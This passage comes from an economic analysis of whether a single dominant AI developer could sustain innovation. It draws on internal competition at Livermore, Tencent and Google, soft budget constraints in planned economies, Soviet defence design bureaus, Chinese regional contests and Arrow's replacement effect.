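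According to Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, a cheap proposal helped persuade the Atomic Energy Commission to open a second weapons laboratory. The physicist Ernest Lawrence was already using a former naval air station at Livermore, California, to build a giant particle accelerator. Young physicists from his Berkeley laboratory had also done well measuring a nuclear test in 1951. Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a projected budget of $600,000.

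The new laboratory was supposed to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Hacker found that at first its mission was vaguer and it mostly supported Los Alamos. Its inexperienced designers started with ideas that Los Alamos had passed over.

The designs that Livermore tested in 1953 and 1954 failed, to the delight of scientists at Los Alamos. Even so, by September 1954 Livermore had well over a thousand staff, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile, which meant making it less than a tenth the size of any existing warhead of that power. The Navy deployed Livermore's design in 1960 (Bartman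 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*). Under a strict version of the parallel strategy, the commission would have closed Livermore as the weaker laboratory after the first round of tests, before it could produce this warhead.

Over the following decades the laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions. The National Academies credit these with much smaller and lighter warheads, and with safer explosives and detonators. This is an expert committee's judgement, and nobody can observe what Los Alamos would have done alone with both budgets. Los Alamos had also managed some competition by itself during the war, when it developed two different bomb designs side by side.

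Several features made this contest unusually good. Nuclear tests showed whether a design worked, and neither the laboratories nor the commission could dispute the result. The United States carried out 1,032 tests between 1945 and 1992. The armed services, which were separate from the commission, decided what kinds of warhead they needed. A laboratory that lost one competition could prepare for the next. The Soviet Union gave the government a strong reason to care about the outcome. Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, adds that Congress supported the competition and that an informal rule discouraged the two laboratories from duplicating each other's work.

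The laboratories also looked for each other's mistakes. Los Alamos showed that an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, which Livermore had been developing, would not work. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, and advised against building it because it thought the design was unsafe, but Washington Monthly reports that Livermore was wrong. The same article quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who says that the best place to hear about the faults of a Livermore project is Los Alamos. A government with one laboratory would have had fewer people able to point out such faults.

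Critics have complained about the cost and effects of this rivalry. In 2005 an Energy Department task force found redundant facilities and "excessive competition" between the laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* notes that people familiar with the system thought political opposition might prevent the government from closing any sites. So a government can struggle to end an internal contest even when it wants to. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (Markoff, 2011) reports that Francis also thinks rivalry between the laboratories drove innovation in the arms race as much as rivalry with the Soviet Union did. If so, the laboratories developed some new weapons as much to beat each other as to meet any military need.

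The contest changed when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. During the Cold War, a losing team could see how its design had performed in a test, but without tests it had to trust the officials who chose the winner. By 2015 the laboratories had not held another full design competition. They had produced competing designs for a new warhead in the Reliable Replacement Warhead study, and a National Academies committee thought both were innovative. But officials did not let the laboratories' experts criticise each other's ideas before the final presentations, and the study left deep resentment at both laboratories. The committee recommended that officials publish the requirements and selection criteria before any future contest.

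### Tencent's race to build WeChat

The Chinese internet company Tencent used a similar method for a consumer product. In 2010 its main messaging service was QQ, which it had designed for desktop computers. QQ had a mobile version, but apps made for smartphones threatened to make the service obsolete. One of them, Mi Talk from the phone maker Xiaomi, came out before Tencent launched WeChat. Allen Zhang, who had built the company's email service, warned Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, that they had to act at once.

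Ma let several teams try. According to the business school IMD, a team in Shenzhen developed the mobile version of QQ, a team in Chengdu built an app around the phone's address book, and Zhang's small team in Guangzhou started from scratch. On this account the three teams had different premises about what people would want, which, by the arithmetic, is the better arrangement. Jiemian's *The rise of China's super app* describes a less varied contest, in which two teams in Tencent's wireless division worked on an identical product. London Business School mentions only one rival team.

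Zhang's team built a prototype much faster than its competitors and launched WeChat in January 2011. The app began to grow rapidly in May, after the team added voice messages. It eventually had more than a billion users.

Zhang worked in Guangzhou, away from Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, which may have helped. The South China Morning Post's *Within WeChat, worries about challengers and life after Allen Zhang* attributes part of WeChat's success to this distance. This explanation fits Foss's suggestion that managers interfere less with work they know less about.

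Ma decided which teams could compete, but the outcome depended largely on the public, who could choose WeChat, QQ or another company's app. QQ, Tencent's older service, lost but stayed open, and some years later it and WeChat each had close to a billion users, according to the news site TechCentral. Mi Talk lost tens of millions of users and closed in February 2021. Tencent could afford to keep both apps because they suited different people and an extra messaging app costs little to run compared with what it can earn.

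Tencent used internal competition widely after this. The NZ Herald counted at least four music apps, three businesses working on virtual reality and two film units. But by 2018 Tencent's managers wanted to change course. South China Morning Post's *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat* reports that the separation between teams was making it harder to share data, ideas and even code. Matthew Brennan, a consultant who follows the company, told the newspaper that internal races suit consumer apps, because people like choice, but work less well for products sold to businesses. A bank buying cloud computing, for example, does not want to deal with three Tencent teams offering incompatible systems.

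WeChat is weak evidence that internal competition works in general, because people study it for its success and hear little about internal races that produced nothing. It is also unclear how much the race inside Tencent contributed. Mi Talk, a competitor's app, was already attracting users, so Zhang's team would have had reason to hurry even if no colleagues had been working on the same problem. A dominant AI developer could set up three rival teams as Tencent did, but it would have no comparable outside competitor to put pressure on them.

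### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google ran two AI laboratories for nine years and then merged them. The engineer Jeff Dean helped found Google Brain in California in 2011, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. For much of this time the two worked on different problems. Google had not set them a common goal, so it did not have to choose a winner. Researchers at Brain helped invent the transformer and built TensorFlow, a widely used program for training neural networks. DeepMind made AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

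The overlap grew when both laboratories began to build large language models. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers reported that most such models were too big for the amount of text used in training. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat models several times its size. A week later, other Google researchers published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on only 780 billion tokens. DeepMind's result implied that the PaLM team could have used its computing time much better.

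This episode supports both sides of the argument about merging. If the laboratories had shared results earlier, Google might have trained a better PaLM for the same money. But a single team with one set of beliefs about model size might not have run the experiments that showed those beliefs were wrong.

Dean firmly supported merging the teams. In an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalls writing a half-page memo that called it silly to divide the company's computing power. The company's best ideas were also spread across teams that hardly worked together. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who came from DeepMind, says in the same interview that AI research used to be more academic and exploratory, but that large models need one focused operation.

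Merging rival teams can make sense when one attempt uses so much of the budget that a second may not be possible. Suppose Google has 100 units of computing power and a competitive model needs 80. If two laboratories get 50 units each, neither can train a competitive model. A merged laboratory can train one and use the remaining 20 units for small experiments, though its managers must agree on one design for the 80 units. Parallel teams made sense for fighter aircraft because a prototype cost a small part of the total.

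Google announced the merger in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes it as an attempt to keep Google from falling behind. In a note to staff, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company needed to work faster and make decisions more simply (Google DeepMind, 2023). Hassabis led the combined unit and Dean became Google's chief scientist. The merger ended the rivalry between the two laboratories, although their researchers could continue their work.

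The merged unit produced the Gemini models. Dean told Fortune (2024) that it had better ideas to build on and could pool its computing power for one large effort. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that by February 2026 Hassabis was dismissing the old picture of Google as a sleeping giant. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led the Artificial Analysis index. This is consistent with the merger having worked, but Google also had huge computing resources and a strong competitor to chase. The people who praise the merger most also ran the merged unit.

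Google could also combine its laboratories without leaving the field short of alternatives. If Gemini's designers had chosen badly, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have been trying other approaches, and Google could have learned from their results. A dominant developer would save just as much by pooling its computing power, but once it merged its teams, nobody would be training a comparable model in a different way.

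### Keeping the teams different

Management research suggests that companies should let teams overlap for a limited time. The management scholar Julian Birkinshaw argued in 2001 that internal competition is most useful while nobody knows which technology or product will succeed. Its main drawbacks are duplicated work and confused customers. In 2005 Birkinshaw and Mats Lingblad described internal competition as overlap in the products, markets and technologies that units are responsible for. They expected more overlap where the market is hard to interpret and where headquarters leaves more decisions to the units.

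This fits Tencent and Google, which both moved towards cooperation as their needs became clearer. But a dominant developer would find it hard to know when the uncertainty has gone. A company in a competitive market that picks a winner too early may see a rival succeed with the approach it dropped, as Oticon did with hearing aids worn inside the ear. Without rivals, nobody would pursue the dropped approach, and the decision would look correct even if it was wrong.

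Rival teams under one owner can still share results. When a nuclear test went badly, the American laboratories shared theirs to find the flaw. Scherer notes that parallel projects become more worthwhile when the teams learn from one another as they go.

Los Alamos and Livermore limit the risk of spreading mistakes by choosing what to share. According to Bartman, they split time on Sierra, a supercomputer at Livermore, equally with a third laboratory, Sandia. But they deliberately wrote their simulation programs separately, so that they could compare answers and an error in one program would not mislead everyone. A dominant AI developer could likewise give its teams shared chips and a shared record of failed experiments, but make each team write its own training code and tests.

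Teams may not want to share, however. Suppose two teams are competing for a budget of 100 credits, and one has found a useful trick. It has a 70% chance of winning if it keeps the trick to itself and a 50% chance if it shares it. Sharing lowers the team's expected budget by 20 credits, even if the trick would save the company far more. Headquarters could pay for shared discoveries, but it would have to know roughly what each was worth, and the team that made the discovery usually knows that best.

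A team can also drift towards whatever headquarters favours, because its members want to be on the winning side when the contest ends. The owner will find this loss hard to see. In the earlier example, the owner is 90% sure of premise X and keeps one of its four teams on Y. If that team quietly switches to X, the chance of success falls only from 0.90 to 0.88 by the owner's estimate. But if the owner is overconfident and the two premises are equally likely, the chance falls from 0.77 to 0.49. The more an owner overrates its favourite approach, the smaller the loss it will perceive when the last team working on an alternative gives up.

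## Funding and closing projects: the record of planned economies

An owner who protects unpopular teams also has to close failing ones, or they will use up the money that new ideas need. A start-up closes when it runs out of money, even if one of its investors still finds it promising. But a dominant developer would decide both which projects start and which ones stop. The governments of planned economies made both kinds of decision for decades, so their record is evidence of how well a single owner makes them.

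### The soft budget constraint

In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state firms in his country could lose money for years without closing, because the state covered their losses. He said these firms had a soft budget constraint, meaning they expected somebody to rescue them from losses. This expectation does harm even in years without a rescue, because managers who count on help have less reason to avoid losses. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, dates the idea to 1976 and disagrees with those who apply it only to bailouts of socialist firms. A bank that is too important to fail also has a soft budget constraint.

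Most early explanations were political, such as governments' fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder who cares only about profit can have the same problem. In a simple version of their model, some teams have quick projects, which cost 1 and return 1.5 after one period. Other teams have slow projects, which cost 1 in the first period and return nothing unless the funder spends another 1, after which they return 1.2. Each team knows which kind it has, but the funder finds out only after spending the first 1.

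A slow project costs 2 and returns 1.2, so it should never start. But once the funder has spent the first 1, that money is gone. Stopping leaves a loss of 1 and continuing leaves a loss of 0.8, so the funder gains 0.2 by continuing. The funder also gains by finishing any other slow project that returns between 1 and 2, so a threat made beforehand to stop all of them is not credible.

Suppose a team gains 0.3 in skills and reputation from finishing a project, and loses 0.1 in wasted effort if the funder stops it halfway. Teams with slow projects will apply if they expect to finish. Suppose also that the funder gains 0.5 from each quick project and loses 0.8 on each slow one it funds to completion. If 70% of teams have quick projects and every team applies, the funder earns an average of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11 per team. If teams believed the funder's threat to stop slow projects, those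 with slow projects would stay away, and the average would be 0.35. If only 60% had quick projects and teams didn't believe the threat, the funder would lose 0.02 per team and might prefer to fund nobody, although most of the ideas were good.

A funder that also cares about the project's team will find it harder to stop a losing project. Suppose a half-finished project needs a second investment of 1 and will return only 0.8. A funder that wants only profit will stop it. A state that also counts the team's benefit of 0.3 will continue, because the total of 1.1 exceeds the investment.

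### Why a second funder makes closure believable

Now suppose that the first funder has only 1 to spend, so a slow project needs a second funder to finish it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the second funder cannot count on getting 1.2 for spending 1, because that return depends on how carefully the first funder supervises the work, which the second funder cannot see.

Suppose a finished slow project sells for 3 if it succeeds and for nothing if it fails. Supervision that gives it a success probability of a costs the first funder 1.875a². A single funder who keeps the whole return will choose a = 0.8. The project then brings in 2.4 on average and supervision costs 1.2, which leaves the net return of 1.2 in the example.

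A second funder who expected that much care would ask for 1.25 if the project succeeded, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But the first funder would then keep only 1.75 of a success and would choose a = 0.47. The second funder would expect this and ask for 2.14 to get its money back. The first would then cut its care to 0.23, and the second would need 4.38, more than the project can ever sell for. The second funder therefore refuses to pay, and the project closes. Teams with slow projects foresee this and do not apply.

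The arrangement works because the funders know less about each other's work than two departments of one company would. If the second funder could see how well the first had supervised the project, it could set its terms accordingly, and the rescue would go ahead. A dominant developer might try to copy the effect by splitting its budget evenly between two committees. But if both committees can read the same experiment logs, they will easily agree on a rescue, and the owner can in any case move money from one to the other.

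Dewatripont and Maskin add that how much free money a funder has matters more than its total size. A large bank that has already lent everything is nearly as strict as a small one. They describe the centre of a planned economy as "too liquid", because it can print money to refinance projects. Large companies can have the same problem. *Soft Budget Constraint and the Optimal Choices* (2009) presents an economic theory that uses soft budgets to explain why a single large firm funds some research projects while several firms jointly fund others.

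### The good projects that close with the bad

Strict funders also prevent good work. Suppose teams able to run a quick project could instead choose an ambitious one, which costs 2 over two periods and returns 3.5. At the end of the first period, the ambitious project looks just like a poor slow one. Funders who think anything unfinished is probably poor will refuse the second payment, so capable teams choose quick projects. The only unfinished projects are then poor ones, so the funders never discover their mistake.

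A funder with money for both periods can support ambitious projects, although it will also pay for some bad ones. It cannot tell which unfinished projects need close supervision, so it supervises all of them less. The results below assume that 70% of teams are capable.

| Who funds the projects | What capable teams do | Average gain per team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several small funders | Quick projects | 0.35 |
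| One large funder, no ambitious projects available | Quick projects | 0.11 |
| One large funder, ambitious projects available | Ambitious projects | 0.56 |

Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might explain why German and Japanese companies, which borrowed long-term from large banks, seemed more patient than British and American ones. The single funder does better in the last row because the ambitious projects return a lot and most teams can carry them out. If those projects returned 2.8 instead of 3.5, the single funder would do worse than the small funders.

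Much AI research resembles the ambitious projects, because some methods can be shown to work only at full scale. A dominant developer could wait for results, as Lange expected his planning board to do. We cannot tell from the model whether planners would use this freedom well, because that depends on which projects they are offered and what they believe about those projects.

### Kornai's list of new products

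In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), Kornai listed dozens of products that had changed daily life since the Russian revolution of 1917, and recorded where each one first came into use. He found that capitalist economies had introduced every revolutionary product for civilian use, including the computer, the mobile phone and the internet. The socialist economies had at most developed new military products.

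Kornai distinguished between inventing something and bringing it into use. In the 1970s the Hungarian engineer Marcell Jánosi designed an early small floppy disk in a hard case. The managers of the state industry had little interest in mass-producing it or selling it worldwide, and Jánosi could not take the design to another company. Kornai argued that under capitalism an inventor could look for money elsewhere, and somebody usually had capital to spare for an experiment that would probably fail. He thought this access to funding mattered as much as the huge rewards for the few who succeeded.

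The list has several weaknesses. Kornai chose the products himself, and a list of things that became famous consumer goods favours economies built around consumers. It also leaves out military products, the field in which the Soviet Union did best. Some civilian cases are open to dispute, such as synthetic rubber, which the Soviet Union made in large factories from 1932, well before the United States did.

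The socialist countries were also poorer than their rivals, and most poor capitalist countries introduced none of these products either. But a rough calculation suggests that wealth is not the whole explanation. If the socialist countries' resources had given them only a 10% chance of introducing each product, the chance that they would introduce none of 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The real chance is higher, because this calculation treats the products as independent, while many of them came from the same few American companies and depended on the same electronics industry.

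Isolation from trade is harder to remove from the comparison. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and an inventor in Budapest could not easily sell to American shops. But the bloc chose much of this isolation, since its own planners decided what to import and export. Kornai's list is good evidence that actual socialist economies rarely brought new consumer products into use, but weaker evidence that single ownership alone was the cause, because these countries were also poor, secretive dictatorships.

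### Why Soviet managers avoided new technology

Soviet factory managers were notoriously cautious, even though a soft budget should make people reckless. Leonid Brezhnev complained in 1971 that firms avoided innovation "as the Devil shies away from incense". Schroeder's *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* (1989) explains their behaviour using the work of the economist Joseph Berliner, who published a long study of the subject in 1976.

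A manager's bonus depended mostly on meeting the output target for the month, quarter and year. Missing the target slightly cost the manager a lot, and exceeding it earned little extra. A new machine stopped the production line while workers installed it and learned to use it. If it then raised output, planners raised the target, a practice that economists call the ratchet.

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month, exactly its target. A new machine would cut output to 80 for three months and then raise it to 110. The factory would make up the 60 lost units within another six months, so the machine is worth having. But the manager would lose three monthly bonuses and never recover them, because the target would then rise to 110 and meeting it would earn only the old bonus.

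Soviet managers who did nothing new were safe, because customers had to take what the planners sent them, and banks and ministries covered losses. Soviet industry lacked the threat of losing one's business to a competitor, which Berliner called the "invisible foot" by analogy with Adam Smith's invisible hand. Managers under pressure to produce new products often made small changes to old ones and classified them as new, which also let them charge more.

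Research institutes often earned bonuses for spending their budgets as planned, which, with soft budgets, encouraged them to start too many projects. Design agencies that earned rewards per design produced trivial designs. The people who had to use the results bore the disruption and resisted adopting them. According to Schroeder, Soviet projects typically took more than twice as long as Western ones to reach production.

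The government knew about the problem and passed major reforms in 1965, 1968, 1973 and 1979. Schroeder argues that they failed because all were still based on the belief that the centre must manage innovation. She compares whole economies, so she cannot isolate the effect of any one rule. Output per worker in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe was about 56% of the level in the main rich market economies in 1960 and about half in 1987.

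A dominant AI developer probably would not copy the monthly targets, but it might still reward the team that runs its flagship model for reliability and steady improvement. That team would then have a strong reason to reject a new design from the company's researchers.

### Competing designers in Soviet defence

Weapons provide the best evidence that socialist economies did not fail at everything. The Soviet Union built fighters, missiles and spacecraft that matched or beat American ones at various times, with one owner and no private investors. In aviation, it did so partly by making design bureaus compete. Designers such as Yakovlev, Lavochkin, Sukhoi, and the partners Mikoyan and Gurevich led separate bureaus, each with its own prototype workshop. The air force issued a requirement, several bureaus built aircraft to meet it, and a state institute flight-tested them. Factories outside the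 bureaus then produced the winning design.

After the Second World War, three Soviet design bureaus built competing swept-wing jet fighters. The air force ordered thousands of MiG-15s from Mikoyan and Gurevich, took 235 of Lavochkin's La-15s and rejected Yakovlev's Yak-30. The losing bureaus kept working and entered later contests. Prototypes cost little compared with a production run, so it was worth funding several designs in parallel.

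Rivalry could also save a designer whom the leadership had given up on. Lavochkin's wartime LaGG-3 fighter was heavy and underpowered, and by early 1942 the government was handing its factories to Yakovlev. Lavochkin spent that winter in a hut beside an airfield, fitting a different engine to the aircraft. A stricter owner would have closed the project before the resulting La-5 flew in March 1942. The La-5 became one of the main Soviet fighters of the war.

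Mark Harrison's *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2006) uses Soviet archives to study how earlier and riskier ideas got money during the search for jet propulsion from 1932 to 1946. Propeller aircraft were known to be approaching their limits, but it was unclear whether rockets, turbines or something else would replace them. Rival inventors proposed projects and competed for state funding in what Harrison calls a quasi-market. They also engaged in rent seeking, trying to get money without producing anything of matching value, and officials controlled this only imperfectly.

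In an earlier version, *The soviet market for inventions* (2001), Harrison finds that individual projects had soft budgets that officials periodically hardened. Officials refinanced some projects and ended others, some projects merged or took over others, and the state punished the rent seeking it detected. The state could therefore close projects, but only after letting them continue for a time, roughly as Dewatripont and Maskin's model predicts for an owner with limited total funds.

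The state also backed failures for a long time. *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* (2002) describes its attempt to power aircraft with steam turbines, which lasted from 1932 to 1939. The idea was not absurd in 1932, and even a sensible portfolio of projects should be expected to include several failures. Seven years was a long time to find out that this one would fail, but officials had little to compare it with because no rival was there to try steam faster or abandon it sooner.

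Harrison was puzzled that anyone in the quasi-market worked hard. A dictator cannot credibly promise to let inventors keep the benefits of their effort, much as headquarters struggles to promise its units their earnings, so inventors should have pursued only quick results. He attributes their longer efforts to reputation, because an inventor who delivered could expect support for the next idea. As rent seeking spread and technical uncertainty fell, the state closed the quasi-market and allocated the work by strict hierarchy.

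In *The Market for Inventions*, Harrison says that the officials knew less about science than the designers they managed, but that the process worked. It kept several lines of research alive and trained people who later designed successful engines. Rival Soviet designers produced good aircraft, but they learned from foreigners which kind of engine to use. The first Soviet jet fighters, which flew in April 1946, used engines based on captured German ones, and the MiG-15 used a copy of a Rolls-Royce engine that Britain had sold to the Soviet Union.

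Soviet defence firms faced a test from their military customer that most civilian firms did not. Harrison and Markevich's *Hierarchies and Markets* describes formal market-like structures inside Stalin's defence industry, the most important of which exchanged weapons for money. The armed forces were separate from the ministries that ran the factories, and they placed inspectors in the plants who could refuse defective goods, which Soviet shoppers could rarely do.

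### Rival designers and the Moon

Soviet rivalry was less productive in the race to the Moon. Sergei Korolev's bureau had built the rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 and carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961, and Valentin Glushko had made its engines. By the early 1960s the two men could not agree on fuel for the N1, a much larger rocket. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, but Glushko refused to build engines that burned them. He had struggled to make large engines of that kind burn steadily, and he wanted chemicals that were easier to store and ignite but highly toxic.

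Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were small, so the N1 needed 30 of them in its first stage, while the American Saturn V needed five. No other engine maker could match Glushko's experience, so one supplier's refusal shaped the design of the whole rocket.

Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer who employed the son of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, had his own plans. In August 1964 the government assigned the Moon landing to Korolev and a flight around the Moon to Chelomei. Khrushchev lost power two months later. In 1965 the government transferred Chelomei's spacecraft to Korolev but kept Chelomei's rocket, so the two bureaus had to combine their designs. Chelomei, now allied with Glushko, also proposed a larger rocket to replace the N1, and the government was still paying for design work on it in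 1967.

Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over. To save time and money, the project had not built a test stand for the complete first stage. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed while that stage was firing. In 1974 the government replaced Mishin with Glushko, who stopped the project when two more rockets were nearly ready. Glushko's next large rocket, which flew in 1987, used kerosene and liquid oxygen in its boosters.

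Soviet leaders let political connections decide who got work, then had one competitor judge another's project. They also split their money among competing plans when even one was too expensive, and kept postponing a choice between them. When Google faced a similar problem, it merged its two AI laboratories.

In the 1970s, the Soviet government also deployed two competing intercontinental missiles, one developed by Chelomei and the other by Mikhail Yangel, after their supporters in the military and the ministries had argued for years. Deploying both may have been reasonable insurance against a fault in one of them, but owners often give the same justification when they fund both sides because it is politically easier.

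### Rivalry, money and an enemy to measure against

Soviet defence had at least three advantages over civilian industry: rival designers, first claim on money and materials, and a foreign enemy whose weapons set the standard. The space programme suggests that rivalry was not the most important. Korolev's greatest successes came before Chelomei was a serious competitor for space missions, and the programme's worst failure, the attempt to land a man on the Moon, came when rivalry was at its height. But a Moon landing was much harder than launching a satellite, and the Soviet government committed to one three years after the United States did and spent less on it.

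The Americans won the race to the Moon without free competition between American programmes. NASA had one owner, chose one plan in 1962 and used private companies as contractors. It also had enough money to test its rocket stages fully on the ground.

Tupolev, Ilyushin and Antonov built airliners as well as military aircraft, so the two can be compared. The bureaus still competed over airliners, but the national airline, Aeroflot, had to buy Soviet aircraft, and airliners didn't have to match an enemy's aircraft in battle. Soviet airliners generally burned more fuel than western ones. The first large Soviet wide-body, the Il-86, entered service in December 1980, almost eleven years after the Boeing 747, with engines of an older type. Similar rivalry between experienced designers was therefore not enough without priority funding and an outside opponent, though the comparison doesn't show which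 of those two mattered more.

A foreign enemy created urgency and also showed Soviet planners what was possible and often how to do it. In 1944 American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and Tupolev's bureau copied one almost part for part. Spies supplied much of the design of the first Soviet atomic bomb. An owner whose enemy is slightly ahead can tell that a project is behind schedule, and can close a line of research when the enemy has found a better one.

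Military competition with the United States also disciplined the Soviet government. Soviet leaders could protect a favourite designer for a while, but a fighter that lost to American aircraft over Korea would have embarrassed them in a way that a poor refrigerator did not. A dominant AI developer would have rival internal teams and probably more money than any other research organisation in history, but it would have no comparable outside competitor to expose its failures.

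### Contests between Chinese regions

A government with no foreign example to follow can still compare its own units with one another. In a 2000 paper on how large organisations motivate managers, Eric Maskin, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu examined when this works. The Soviet Union ran its economy mainly through ministries for each industry, such as steel or machine tools. China left much more to its provinces, each of which had a broad mix of industries, so Beijing could compare provincial leaders with one another.

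Suppose a province's measured growth depends on its leader's effort plus luck. National events, such as a change in trade, affect every province equally, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Local events affect each province independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The luck in one province's growth then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 3²), or 10.4 points, which hides most differences in effort. Subtracting one province's growth from another's cancels the national luck and leaves a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points.

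If a steel minister and a textile minister each have 10.4 points of luck, unrelated to the other's, the difference between their results contains 14.8 points of luck, so comparing them is worse than looking at each alone. When luck varies equally for both, subtracting one result from the other helps only if the correlation between their luck is above one half. Maskin, Qian and Xu used data on Chinese state firms to show that regions were more comparable than industries. They also found that provinces whose economic ranking improved tended to gain places on the Communist Party's Central Committee.

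*Bureaucratic Culture and Innovation* cites two further studies that found Beijing rewarded or punished local officials according to their economies' performance. But in 2012 Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu examined the careers of Central Committee members and found no evidence that economic growth earned them higher rank. Connections to senior leaders, education and the collection of tax revenue mattered more. Officials can also falsify the figures they are judged on. In 2017 the provincial government of Liaoning admitted that it had inflated its fiscal figures for several years.

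Beijing could also try a policy in some regions without adopting it everywhere. When some villages in Anhui province began farming plots by household in 1978, against national policy, provincial leaders tolerated it. Harvests rose, and within about five years the practice spread across China. A provincial leader could permit the experiment without first persuading Beijing, although Beijing could have ended it.

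Xu has since become more pessimistic. In *The Pitfalls of a Centralized Bureaucracy* (2019), he argues that China solved its incentive problem only partly and temporarily, early in its reforms. One likely reason is that provinces were easy to rank on growth when almost everybody wanted more of it. Ranking them on several goals at once is harder, especially when one of those goals is invention.

Recent studies disagree about how much local governments support innovation. Tu (2026), in *Fiscal decentralization, local government innovation preference, and enterprise technological innovation*, finds that giving local governments more control over public money encouraged innovation in state-owned firms. But *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* finds that government funds prefer more mature companies than private funds do. Many public funders may therefore still leave the youngest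 and riskiest ideas to others.

Units are harder to compare when they try different things. Provinces are easy to compare because they do similar things under similar conditions. If an AI developer gives four teams the same data, chips and goal, it can judge their effort fairly well, but the teams are likely to share the same mistakes. If it gives them different premises, at least one is more likely to succeed, but the developer loses much of its ability to tell whether the others were lazy, unlucky or wrong. Separate companies face this problem less often because each investor only has to decide whether to keep funding one of them.

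### A developer that need not close anything

Scarce computing time would help make a dominant developer's budgets hard. In the first example, the funder continued the slow project because it had no better use for the second investment of 1. If a developer could use the same chips for a project that returns 1.5, it would gain by closing one that returns 1.2, so its teams would believe its threats to close projects. But a developer with a large monopoly profit could buy more chips. To keep computing time scarce, it could commit nearly all of it at the start of each year and refuse to add any, although its teams would know that it could change its mind.

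A dominant developer should be more patient with small projects than with large ones. A three-person team with an odd idea costs it almost nothing, and both Livermore and the La-5 show how much it can lose by closing such a team early. A failing flagship project can use up the computing power of a hundred small ones, and its sponsors are the senior people who would have to admit the mistake. An owner under no pressure will be tempted to close small teams to look disciplined while rescuing the flagship.

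Closing a project also does less damage if somebody can reverse the decision. An AI developer can store a project's code, data and trained model at little cost, so that a later team could continue the work. It would help if that team did not need permission from whoever closed the project. Kuznetsov kept dozens of engines from the abandoned Soviet N1 rocket in storage despite an order to destroy them. In 2013, about forty years later, the American company Orbital Sciences launched its Antares rocket on two of them.

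## The incentive to replace one's own product

An old design in storage remains available, but customers don't benefit from it until the owner decides to sell it. The same is true of a better design from an internal rival, and the owner may prefer to keep selling a flagship model that already makes money.

### Arrow's replacement effect

Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from its product and would earn 100 from a new one. Customers would buy the new product in place of the old, so the monopolist would gain only 40. A newcomer that took over the whole market would gain 100, because it has no existing profit to lose. If development costs 50, only the newcomer would develop the product.

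The economist Kenneth Arrow worked this out for cost-reducing inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), and economists now call it the replacement effect. In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant costs $60 a month per subscriber to run, and 100 − p million people subscribe at a price of $p a month. A monopolist would charge $80, sign up 20 million people and earn $400 million a month. If a new method cut the running cost to $40, the monopolist would charge $70, sign up 30 million people and earn $900 million a month. The method is therefore worth $500 million a month to the monopolist.

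Now suppose many companies sell the assistant, so competition holds the price at $60 and 40 million people subscribe. An outside inventor could license the method to all the companies for $20 per subscriber and earn $800 million a month. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger improvement.

| New running cost | Monopolist's gain ($ million a month) | Outside inventor's gain ($ million a month) | Ratio |
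| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $59 | 20.25 | 40 | 1.98 |
| $40 | 500 | 800 | 1.60 |
| $10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.25 |

For the largest improvement, the two gains differ by $400 million, the profit the monopolist was already making. But the monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally greatest for small improvements. On this reasoning, a dominant AI developer would be slow to make routine improvements but would have little reason to hold back a model worth many times the current one.

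Arrow's result does not cover every kind of invention. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a secure monopolist can gain more than a newcomer from a new product that sells alongside the old one. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from the old product and would earn 130 from selling both, a gain of 70. A newcomer selling only the new product would have to compete with the old one on price and would earn 50. A developer adding a robot controller to its range might be in the monopolist's position, but one replacing its main assistant probably would not.

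### When a newcomer might do it first

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that a monopolist may not be able to keep earning 60. If it doesn't develop the new product, a newcomer may, and competition could cut the monopolist's profit to 30. Developing the product is then worth 100 − 30 = 70, so the monopolist develops it.

The monopolist may also outspend the newcomer, because two competitors usually earn less between them than one monopolist would. If the monopolist earns 100 alone but would earn 30 beside a newcomer earning 55, the newcomer will pay at most 55 to enter the market, and the monopolist will pay up to 70 to keep it out.

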